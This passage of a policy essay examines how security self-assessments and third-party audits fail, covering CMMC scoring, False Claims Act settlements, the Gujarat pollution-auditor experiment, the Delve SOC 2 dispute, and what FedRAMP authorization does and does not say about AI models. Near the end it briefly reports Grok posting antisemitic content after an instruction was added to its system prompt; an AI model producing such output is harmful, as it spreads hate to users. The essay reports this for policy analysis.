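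Grants avoid that risk, but Congress was considering only a small program. A Senate bill would give small firms and new entrants up to $100,000 each toward a Level 2 assessment, which the Pentagon estimates costs $102,000. It would cap the program at $50 million, enough for 500 full grants, or fewer than one for every 200 small businesses in SBA's count. The bill stalled in July 2026.

CSIS also suggests reducing the number of systems and suppliers that need a Level 2 assessment. The Pentagon could label less information as CUI, define more precisely which systems an assessment covers, and discourage primes from demanding Level 2 where Level 1 is enough. Suppose only eight of Harrow's 60 employees need the Army's records. If Harrow keeps them on a separate network that only those eight can use, the other employees' computers may not need to meet the Level 2 standard. At $1,500 a year for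 each user's security software (an invented price), Harrow's annual bill would fall from $90,000 to $12,000. The records would be at least as safe, since fewer people could reach them.

This is a better first step than dropping the assessor, since it cuts spending that protects nothing sensitive. But it requires more work from the Pentagon, because Harrow can't separate the Army's records from its other files unless the Army tells it which ones are CUI.

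The task force's options included several of these ideas. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (October 27, 2026) reported short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems says they include clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors and clearer limits on which systems need protection. Slower changes include giving credit for work done under other security standards, changing the time allowed to fix some gaps and moving to revision 3. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. None of these changes had been approved when Hive Systems wrote on October 30, and Overwatch Tools reported that Phase II was still suspended on November 23.

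## When the certified system and the real one differed

With Phase II suspended, the Pentagon again relies mainly on the scores contractors give themselves. In January 2021, the Massachusetts defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110. Eighteen months later, a consultant it had hired put the score at -142. Gaps this large can last for years before the government learns of them, and they also occur in cloud services that private assessors have examined.

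### How the Pentagon scores a network

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets the scoring rules. A contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement in NIST SP 800-171, and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet, with larger deductions for gaps that could do more damage.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | What a gap could cause | Example of a gap |
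|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Serious exploitation of the network or theft of CUI | Anyone can log in |
| 3 | 14 | Contained harm to the network or its data | CUI on a mobile device is unencrypted |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect harm | Old usernames go to new people too soon |
| No score possible | 1 | The assessor has nothing to assess against | There is no written security plan |

For two of the 44 five-point requirements, multifactor authentication and encryption, a contractor loses only three points if it has partly implemented the requirement. A contractor that has a security plan but meets none of the other requirements would lose (44 × 5) + (14 × 3) + 51 = 313 points from the starting score of 110, leaving it with the lowest possible score, -203.

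Suppose Harrow meets every requirement except three. It doesn't control the use of USB drives (5 points), it requires multifactor login only for administrators and remote users (3 points), and it reuses old usernames too soon (1 point). Its score is 110 - 9 = 101. Harrow earns no points for a plan to close these gaps until it has carried out the plan.

The rules are more lenient in other places, so even an honest score of 110 can include machines that don't meet the standard. If a software update breaks a security measure that used to work, the contractor keeps its points as long as it is properly working on a fix, with no set deadline. Specialized factory equipment that can't meet a requirement also counts as meeting it if the security plan describes the exception.

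CMMC uses the same scale, according to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, and its 80% threshold for a conditional pass is 88 points. The Pentagon assigns "low" confidence to any score a contractor gives itself. It assigns "medium" confidence if its staff review the security plan and "high" if they also verify that the measures are in place.

### MORSE's missing 246 points

MORSE's score of 104 meant that it had lost only six points, for instance through two three-point gaps. At -142, it had lost 252 of the possible 313. The company accepted responsibility for the main facts in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), which gives these dates:

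| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSE reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | Its consultant finds a score of -142 |
| January 2023 | A whistleblower sues on the government's behalf |
| March 2023 | The government subpoenas MORSE's cybersecurity records |
| June 2023 | MORSE corrects its score to 57 |
| October 2023 | It reports 82 |
| May 2024 | It reports 110 |
| March 2025 | It agrees to pay $4.6 million |

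The consultant found that MORSE had implemented only about 22% of the requirements. Of the 72 repair plans the consultant proposed, 28 dealt only with documentation and 44 included technical work. MORSE had also let an outside company host its email for more than four years without making sure the host met FedRAMP's moderate standard or an equivalent.

MORSE did not admit that it knew in January 2021 that the score was wrong, and it may have misread the requirements. But a misreading is hard to believe as the explanation for a gap of 246 points, and it cannot explain why MORSE left the 104 in the Pentagon's database for almost 11 months after July 2022, until three months after the subpoena. Its first two corrected scores were both below the 88 that CMMC later required.

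The consultant worked for MORSE and reported only to MORSE. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, the whistleblower was the company's head of security and received 18.5% of the settlement, or $851,000. If MORSE had needed an outside certificate in 2021, a competent assessor would probably have found many of the same gaps a year and a half before the consultant did.

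### A perfect score, and a score for a network that didn't exist

LOGZONE, an Alabama company that supports Navy logistics, gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In 2024 the Pentagon's assessment center scored it at -170. LOGZONE settled in June 2026. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* places the alleged failings between May 2021 and March 2025, so some of them apparently continued after the 2024 assessment.

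In December 2020, Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the university, reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*, the government's complaint alleged that there was no campus-wide computer system and that the score described a "fictitious" environment that held no defense data. The complaint also alleged that a lab doing sensitive cyber-defense research for the Pentagon ran no antivirus software until December 2021.

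Georgia Tech Research Corporation "strictly denies the allegations" in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with it, and no court ruled on them. If they are true, a reviewer who rechecked the arithmetic behind the score of 98 might have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to ask which computers the score covered and then visit the lab.

### Who told the government

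The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million through nine cybersecurity settlements in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its fact sheet *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*. The fact sheet also reports that such settlements more than tripled in each of the past two years. If that refers to the money, the total was below about $17 million in fiscal 2024 and below about $6 million in fiscal 2023. The department published its 2025 figures in January 2026, so the fiscal 2026 total is not due until early 2027.

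These sums are small by False Claims Act standards. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* shows that cybersecurity cases accounted for less than 1% of that year's recoveries and that most of the money came from health care.

| Company | Settled | Amount | Who revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity |
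| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | Former employee |
| MORSE | 2025 | $4.6 million | Head of security |
| Honeywell Aerospace | August 2026 | $2.04 million | Former employee |
| Aero Turbine and its owner | 2025 | $1.75 million | The company itself |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Two former members of the cybersecurity team |
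| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Government assessment |

The four settlements from 2026 total about $20.5 million. In the largest, the government alleged that ILC had stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*). The Johnson Controls figures come from AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement.

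Whistleblowers brought seven of the nine cases. Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025) identifies the Raytheon whistleblower, and several of the others had also worked in security, so they knew the systems well. Aero Turbine reported itself and got credit for it, according to Greenberg Traurig. A government assessment exposed LOGZONE. None of the nine cases is known to have started with a breach or a warning from a private assessor.

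Insiders may report more than assessors do because they can be paid for it, not because they notice more. The False Claims Act gives successful whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money recovered, while nobody pays an assessor for reporting a client. Whistleblowers also start most cases in other fields. In fiscal 2025, they filed 1,297 suits under the Act, while the government itself opened 401 investigations.

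Auditors did find problems at Health Net Federal Services, which administered health benefits for military families. The government alleged that Health Net was slow to scan for known vulnerabilities and fix them, and that it ignored warnings from outside security auditors and its own audit department. Health Net and its parent company paid $11.2 million in 2025. As with MORSE's consultant, accurate findings had little effect when only the client had to read them.

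### Two cases from certified cloud services

An outside assessment should catch a false self-assessment, unless the vendor deceives the assessor too. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged Hillmer, a former Accenture manager, with deceiving assessors. The charges concern a cloud platform that six agencies used or planned to use, under contracts worth about $250 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

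The indictment says employees and consultants repeatedly warned Hillmer that the platform was not ready for FedRAMP's high level. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) reports that one warning came in June 2020 from a firm that had reviewed the platform's security documents. The platform allegedly lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, Hillmer is accused of hiding these gaps from assessors in 2020 and 2021 and of telling colleagues to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. Prosecutors also say Hillmer misled the Army into sponsoring the platform for a Pentagon authorization.

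Hillmer pleaded not guilty to charges including wire fraud and obstructing a federal audit. The indictment doesn't name the employer, but Accenture told FedScoop that it had reported the matter to the government after an internal review.

If the charges are true, these assessors were deceived, whereas those in the GCC High review allegedly knew they were missing information. Harrow could deceive an assessor in the same way by demonstrating its login controls on a test server that no customer uses. An independent assessor who saw only that server might pass Harrow in good faith. The assessor would do better to pick servers at random from Harrow's bills for computing power, because Harrow would struggle to keep a working server off the bill.

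In the other case, ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US government cloud systems. Because the engineers could not work on the Pentagon's systems directly, American "digital escorts" entered commands for them. Some escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said it had followed government requirements, and it stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud after the report.

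The Justice Department had wanted only US citizens to maintain its service, but Microsoft did not mention in its security plan that engineers in China were helping to run it. The department could have read the whole plan, and an assessor could have confirmed that every measure in it worked, without either learning about those engineers. Journalists later uncovered the arrangement.

### Three kinds of drift

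The cases differ in when the gap opened and whether anyone was looking at that part of the system. They fall into three kinds.

In some cases, the vendor never had the security it reported. LOGZONE and MORSE are examples, as is the Accenture platform if the charges are true. Georgia Tech's alleged score is another, though in that case the lab that held the real data also went unexamined.

A system can meet the requirements when someone checks it and later stop meeting them. None of the cases above clearly fits this pattern. Health Net comes closest, because a network can become unsafe without changing if hackers discover a new weakness and nobody fixes it. The lack of cases doesn't show that such drift is rare, because a company that doesn't notice the change has made an honest mistake, which the False Claims Act doesn't cover.

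Sometimes the certification documents are accurate but leave out something that matters to the customer and that the assessors did not examine. Microsoft's engineers in China are the main example.

| Kind of drift | A certificate that lasts three years | Continuous monitoring | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False from the start | Good chance, if the assessor tests the real system | Good chance, if the checks run on the real system | Possible, usually years later |
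| True once, then changed | Only at the next assessment | Best chance | Only if the vendor knows and keeps claiming payment |
| True on paper, but unexamined | Poor chance | Poor chance | Only if the vendor's claims or promises covered the missing fact |

A three-year certificate is most useful against claims that were false from the start, because an assessor checks them before the government relies on them. It protects poorly against later changes. If a change is equally likely at any point in the three years, the next assessment is 18 months away on average. The Pentagon's contracting rules, in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, also require the company to affirm its compliance every year, but this helps only if the company has checked that it still complies.

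Continuous monitoring could detect the same change within a day. It might also have exposed the alleged gaps in the Accenture platform, since a system without logging can't send the logs that an automated check requires. But the program running the check would have to treat missing data as a failure, and the vendor must not be able to point the check at a test server.

Monitoring would probably have missed the engineers in China, because when an escort enters a command, the log may show only an authorized American user. To catch this kind of drift, someone has to ask what the security plan leaves out, such as who gives instructions to the people with access, because checking the same items more often wouldn't reveal it.

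### What liability can and can't do

The threat of a lawsuit changes behavior. MORSE corrected its score three months after the subpoena and reported full compliance less than a year after that. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, says it found the problems after the purchase and fixed them by October. It still shared in the consequences of ILC's earlier conduct, which gives buyers of defense contractors a reason to check for false scores themselves.

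But liability can take years to establish. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the whistleblower at Honeywell Aerospace sued in March 2022, and the company settled in August 2026 without admitting liability. The alleged failings continued until December 2023, 21 months after the suit began. The law keeps such suits secret at first so that the government can investigate, and the data may stay exposed in the meantime. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026) doesn't state whether anyone stole data from the company's network, but a payment four years later could not have undone a theft.

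Liability also depends on someone who knows about the problem and is willing to report it. Several engineers at a large company may notice that a score is too high, but at Harrow, the only employee who understands the network may also have filled in the score. A whistleblower's reward would also be smaller at Harrow, because it is a share of the recovery and Harrow's contracts are small. The two Georgia Tech whistleblowers waited more than three years and received $201,250 between them.

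The penalties may not deter a firm that expects to get away with it. The Act allows triple damages, but MORSE and Georgia Tech each paid exactly twice the amount labeled restitution in their agreements, and Honeywell paid 2.1 times. LOGZONE paid $507,144, less than the $593,800 that SBA says a small firm might have to spend on CMMC. If Harrow could save $150,000 by leaving its gaps open and would pay $500,000 if caught, then on those figures alone cheating would save it money on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 30%. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower that threshold, and Honeywell paid another $350,000 for the whistleblower's legal costs. But for a small firm with no whistleblower, the chance of getting caught could be much lower than even the reduced threshold.

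Nobody knows how likely a contractor that exaggerates its score is to be caught, because settlements reflect only the cases that surface. Nine settlements in a year could mean that ten contractors had exaggerated their scores or that a thousand had. The rise in settlements since 2023 could reflect more cheating, more whistleblowers or more interest from prosecutors.

If the Pentagon's assessment center randomly selected 100 self-assessed contractors and compared each one's reported score with its own findings, it could estimate the share with seriously inflated scores to within about ten percentage points. Random selection would give every self-assessed contractor some chance of inspection, whether or not it employed a potential whistleblower. An assessment visit can also support a False Claims Act case, as in LOGZONE, where the government's assessors found the gaps and the company's perfect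 score was already on file.

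## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

A government can randomly check assessors as well as the firms they assess. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested such checks on pollution auditors, and also changed who chose and paid them. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

### What an auditor gains from leniency

Harrow chooses and pays its assessor and can replace it, while the agencies that read the assessor's report usually can't tell whether the assessment was careful.

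Let *r* be how much a strict report raises the chance that Harrow will switch assessors, *F* the future profit the assessor would lose if Harrow switched, and *c* the money the assessor saves by skipping tests. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches a lenient report, and *D* the damage to the assessor if that happens. The assessor gains from leniency when *r* × *F* + *c* is greater than *q* × *D*.

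Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assessor expects $200,000 in future profit from Harrow, that being strict raises the chance of losing that profit by 50 percentage points, and that skipping tests saves $20,000. The assessor then gains $120,000 from being lenient, before any penalty. If getting caught would cost it $2 million but the chance is only 2%, the expected penalty is $40,000. The chance of getting caught would have to be above 6% for the assessor to do better by being strict.

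| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Expected penalty | Bribe needed to buy leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow chooses and pays | $120,000 | $40,000 | None |
| The government assigns the assessor at a fixed fee | $20,000 | $40,000 | Over $20,000 |
| Harrow chooses, but 20% of reports get a re-check | $120,000 | $400,000 | Over $280,000 |
| Assignment and re-checks together | $20,000 | $400,000 | Over $380,000 |

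The table assumes that a re-check always exposes a lenient report. Assignment alone makes honest reporting more profitable, but Harrow could reverse that with a modest bribe. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) argue for combining the measures for this reason in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Re-checks without assignment also have a weakness, because a reputation for leniency still attracts other clients. Higher pay achieves little by itself, since an auditor can keep the extra money and go on skipping the work.

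A reputation for honesty can also be worth money. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices, even in Gujarat. But they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

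### The audits before and after the change

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit. For the plants in the experiment, this meant hiring a private firm to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

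The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
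- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. They tested for the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

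Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

| Out of 100 pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85 | 67 |
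| Within the limit, according to the re-check | 56 | 62 |
| Excess reports of compliance | 29 | 5 |

(These are rounded figures derived from the study's regression results.)

Under the old system, the false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles such as soot and dust, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the re-checks did. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who never took a sample could write down a number slightly below the limit, so the plant would look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

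Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

### Less pollution, but little more compliance

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was lower under the new system by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

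The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many could cut their pollution a lot and still be over the limit. For one measure of water pollution, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per liter, but re-checks at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191. The average cut in water pollution, 0.3 standard deviations, would bring a plant at that average down to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

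The dirtiest plants responded most because the regulator was most likely to punish them severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. An honest report therefore changed little for a plant slightly over the limit. Accurate reports would also have little effect on a cloud provider if agencies already depended on its service too much for a refusal to be practical, as with GCC High.

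The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the fall. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

They also estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The estimate of the harm from pollution may not fit Gujarat, and the costs leave out some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

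### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment changed who paid the auditors, but it can't show how much difference that made by itself, because every plant under the new system got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, a year before the accuracy bonus began, so the other three parts of the system probably had an effect without it. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. The timing suggests that the bonus contributed, but the researchers did not randomize its start date, so something else could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise re-check.

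Keeping client payment but adding better rules therefore differs from the Gujarat reform. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and clients, and limits on selling other services. It also suggests that disclosing the terms of an audit may help when the client pays. These rules are sensible, as is CMMC's ban on assessors judging the results of their own advice, but Gujarat's old system also had safeguards, and its auditors still expected their next fee from the plant they were auditing.

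*Outsider Oversight* (2022) goes further, citing the experiment to argue that AI companies should ideally not choose or pay their auditors. It describes the pool as government-distributed funding, but the researchers raised the money for the study, so the experiment doesn't show that a government would keep paying. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) gives a reason to keep a private market. It warns that the hope of repeat business threatens auditors' independence, but expects private firms to expand faster when demand rises, which could help avoid queues like those at FedRAMP.

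The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants and auditors might have found ways to collude with the colleges doing the re-checks. In each year, about 30% of plants under the new system filed no audit report, much the same as under the old one. Missing reports are less of a problem in government purchasing, because a vendor can't make the sale without one.

### Where a second measurement is harder

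The re-checks worked because the colleges could take another sample from the same pipe or chimney with the same equipment. Some security checks are almost as easy to repeat. Another assessor can try to log in to Harrow's system without a second form of identification, or count the servers that last night's scan missed.

It is harder to re-check a judgment about whether the system's design is safe. A second assessor of GCC High would have needed the same information about encryption that the first assessor lacked. Even with full access, two honest experts may disagree about how serious a weakness is.

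Suppose an honest assessor's findings differ from the re-check 20% of the time and a lenient assessor's differ 40% of the time. Over five re-checks, the lenient assessor would average two mismatches, but about one in four honest assessors would also have at least two. An accuracy bonus would therefore penalize some honest work, and assessors might start predicting what the checker will say instead of giving their own view. Gujarat's auditors filed about 13,000 readings in two years, so chance differences mostly averaged out, but an assessor that reviews six cloud services a year produces far fewer overall judgments to compare.

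Re-checking an AI model sometimes takes little work. If the assessor kept its test questions and the vendor kept the exact version of the model, a second team could run the same test within hours. But a model may answer the same question differently each time, and the vendor may have replaced the tested version by then. Repeating the test would show whether the assessor reported the results honestly, but not whether the questions covered what Harrow's users would ask.

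Random assignment is also more expensive for complex systems. A pollution auditor needs about a day for each visit, while a new assessor might spend weeks learning how Harrow's service works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this learning is expensive. Harrow would then pay for it less often and still couldn't dismiss the assessor over an unfavorable report.

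### The dispute over Delve

Many software companies, including AI start-ups, show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how well the company protects customer data. Other companies sell platforms that speed up getting the report, and some of them refer their customers to auditors. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that auditors could call their independence into question by accepting unrealistic deadlines, or referrals from a platform that promised favorable outcomes.

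An auditor can depend more on a platform that refers clients to it than on any single client. In a hypothetical case where a platform sends an auditor 100 clients a year and the auditor earns $2,000 in profit on each report, the auditor would risk $200,000 a year by upsetting the platform, compared with $2,000 by upsetting one client.

A month later, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, of abusing this kind of arrangement. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported the writer's claims that Delve had fabricated evidence of security controls, generated identical audit reports and used unaccredited firms overseas. It also reported that several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, said they were moving to rival platforms. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the writer was a former client,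 and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory.

Delve's founders deny the allegations and call them a "coordinated smear campaign". Delve says it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard templates. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stressed that the allegations were unproven.

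Similar wording doesn't prove the reports are false, because two companies with similar systems could honestly use the same template. Testing whether the controls described in 20 randomly chosen reports existed would provide better evidence. Delve has offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, which could expose false reports. But Delve introduces customers to the auditor, and customers decide whether to accept, so those with the most to hide can decline. In Gujarat, the re-checks covered a random sample of readings, which neither the plants nor the auditors chose.

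The accounting profession has responded to the wider problem. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, describes May 2026 guidance for accountants who review other firms' work. If an audit firm's deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers may pull several of its SOC 2 files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This could catch an auditor who copied the same report for every client. Reviewers would have more trouble spotting a false report written for one client, because they check the auditor's files and not the client's computers.

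## What a FedRAMP authorization says about an AI model

An AI company can show business customers a SOC 2 report, but it needs FedRAMP authorization to sell a cloud service across the federal government. By late 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity were available to agencies through authorized services. The authorization covers the service that delivers a model, and the vendor can usually change the model inside that service without a new review.

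### How AI services moved up the queue

The January 2024 draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* would have let three chat interfaces, three code generators and three image generators move ahead of other products in the authorization queue. The Trump administration later dropped the framework, according to The Daily Scoop Podcast's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP*.

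In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) started a new priority for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and control over what each employee can do;
- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learned from that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise;
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or get a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
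- be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing list of products that agencies can buy;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of these criteria concerns the quality or safety of a model's answers. The demand requirement also favors companies that are already well known. Harrow had only one interested benefits agency, so it would have needed four more agencies or the council's recommendation.

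ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and Perplexity became the second in November 2025 (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). OpenAI had planned to finish the low-level authorization by early November 2025, but FedRAMP dates the certification to January 9, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced moderate-level authorization on April 27. Perplexity's low-level certification dates from February 1, 2026 (FedRAMP, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*). Will reported in November that the company had since received the first full 20x certification at the moderate level.

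Other companies used clouds that FedRAMP had already approved. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* explains that Gemini for Government gets its high-level status from a Google Cloud package certified in December 2019. Gemini for Government also has a separate low-level certification under 20x. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's government clouds and in its own application, Claude for Government. A guide from the vendor Precision Federal lists Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service at the high level, with a choice of models that lags behind the commercial version.

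| Service | Highest level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | High | Part of a package certified in December 2019 |
| Claude for Government | High | By July 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI Service | High | By April 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | Moderate | April 2026 |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Moderate | By November 2026 |
| Grok for Government | None | As of May 2026 |

The level limits what an agency can put into the service. Google Cloud describes the low level as covering minimally sensitive information that the agency could release to the public. The benefits agency's case files would need more protection.

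### What the review of ChatGPT covers

OpenAI gives agencies a package of evidence about ChatGPT Enterprise. It sets out what the assessment covered, which features the authorization supports and which security tasks the agency has to do itself. An agency could expect the package to help with only some of its questions:

| Question | Does the security review cover it? |
|---|---|
| Who can log in, and what can they see? | Yes |
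| Does OpenAI encrypt conversations? | Yes |
| Would the logs show an intruder? | Yes |
| How quickly does OpenAI fix known software flaws? | Yes |
| How often are the answers wrong? | No |
| Which requests does the model refuse? | No |
| Could the model help someone make a weapon? | No |
| What data did OpenAI train the model on? | No |
| Did OpenAI run the safety tests it promised? | No |

In a 2024 draft that it later abandoned, FedRAMP said that every authorization review considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and does not certify the "nature or quality" of what the service does. On whether its own models are authorized, Anthropic says that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that models are "software components, not cloud services".

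Integrity is the one term that might seem to cover a model's answers. If a hacker altered Harrow's tool so that its summaries left out medical reports, that would be a security failure of the kind FedRAMP's requirements are meant to prevent. But Harrow could still meet every requirement if the model left out the same reports because of how its developer had trained it.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that OpenAI does not train models on data from customers of these products. An agency can therefore expect its files to stay out of future models, but it cannot learn from this promise what data the current model was trained on.

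It makes sense to keep the review this narrow, because a security assessor has no special skill in judging medical summaries and the right test depends on what each agency wants the model to do. But officials who see "FedRAMP High" beside a product's name could easily take it as a judgment on the model. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists 21 built-in models that support government security levels, eight from Google and 13 from Anthropic. They range from small, cheap models to some of the strongest available, and none of them existed when FedRAMP certified the underlying package in 2019. Monitoring has continued since then, but only of the cloud's security.

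The same guidance shows that the product employees use may differ from the authorized one on the first day. Some features of Gemini for Government are outside the authorization but on by default. Agencies can turn some of them off manually. For those that can't be turned off, Google advises agencies to train their staff not to use them.

### How a model changes under the same name

Suppose Harrow built its case-search tool on a larger company's model. In March, the benefits agency tests the tool on 500 old case files and finds that 2% of the summaries miss something important. By September that figure could be wrong, even if Harrow hasn't changed its own code.

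A developer may replace a model after an agency has tested it. OpenAI offers its FedRAMP customers the latest family of models, including fixed versions called snapshots, but no "legacy" models, so an agency can't indefinitely keep the version it tested. Anthropic likewise updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial releases.

The developer may also have kept the model and changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that most chatbots receive before the user's question. Adding one line to these instructions can change a chatbot's behavior a great deal. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts on the social network X. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that someone had apparently added an instruction telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims, and that xAI later removed it.

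Routing is harder to notice. A service may send each request to one of several models, such as a cheaper one for easy questions. If the company changes how it sorts requests, more of the agency's files may go to a model that did badly on them.

Many of these changes are improvements. The newest version of ordinary software is usually the safest to run, and a new model is often more accurate than the old one. But a model that is more accurate on average can still do worse at one agency's work. A new model might cut Harrow's overall error rate from 2% to 1% yet misread more of the doctors' handwritten notes.

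### Whether a model update triggers a notice

FedRAMP's current rules on changes, in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), include two AI examples, while the May 2025 draft guidance had none. Adding models to an approved AI service is an "adaptive" change, as long as doing so doesn't expose federal data to a new service. Adding an AI capability that uses federal data in a new way is "transformative", for instance if the provider starts training on that data or sends it to another company.

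The rules don't mention the other ways a model can change, so most of this table is interpretation:

| Change | Likely category | When agencies hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a new model | Adaptive | Up to 10 business days after the change |
| Training on federal data | Transformative | 30 business days before, and again 10 days before |
| Replacing the model behind an existing name | Probably adaptive | Up to 10 business days after the change |
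| Rewriting the system prompt or relaxing refusals | Perhaps not significant | Perhaps never |
| Sending more requests to a cheaper approved model | Perhaps routine | Perhaps never |

The last two rows depend on what counts as a significant change. In 2025, FedRAMP used a NIST definition under which a change is significant if it is likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". An instruction that makes a chatbot ruder or less truthful may affect neither. The current rules also treat "tuning performance configurations" as routine, and a provider could argue that routing is this kind of tuning.

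A new model therefore usually triggers a notice, but the notice comes late and is about security. It must give the reason for the change, the effect on customers, and an analysis of the business or security impact. It does not have to include test results on the model's answers.

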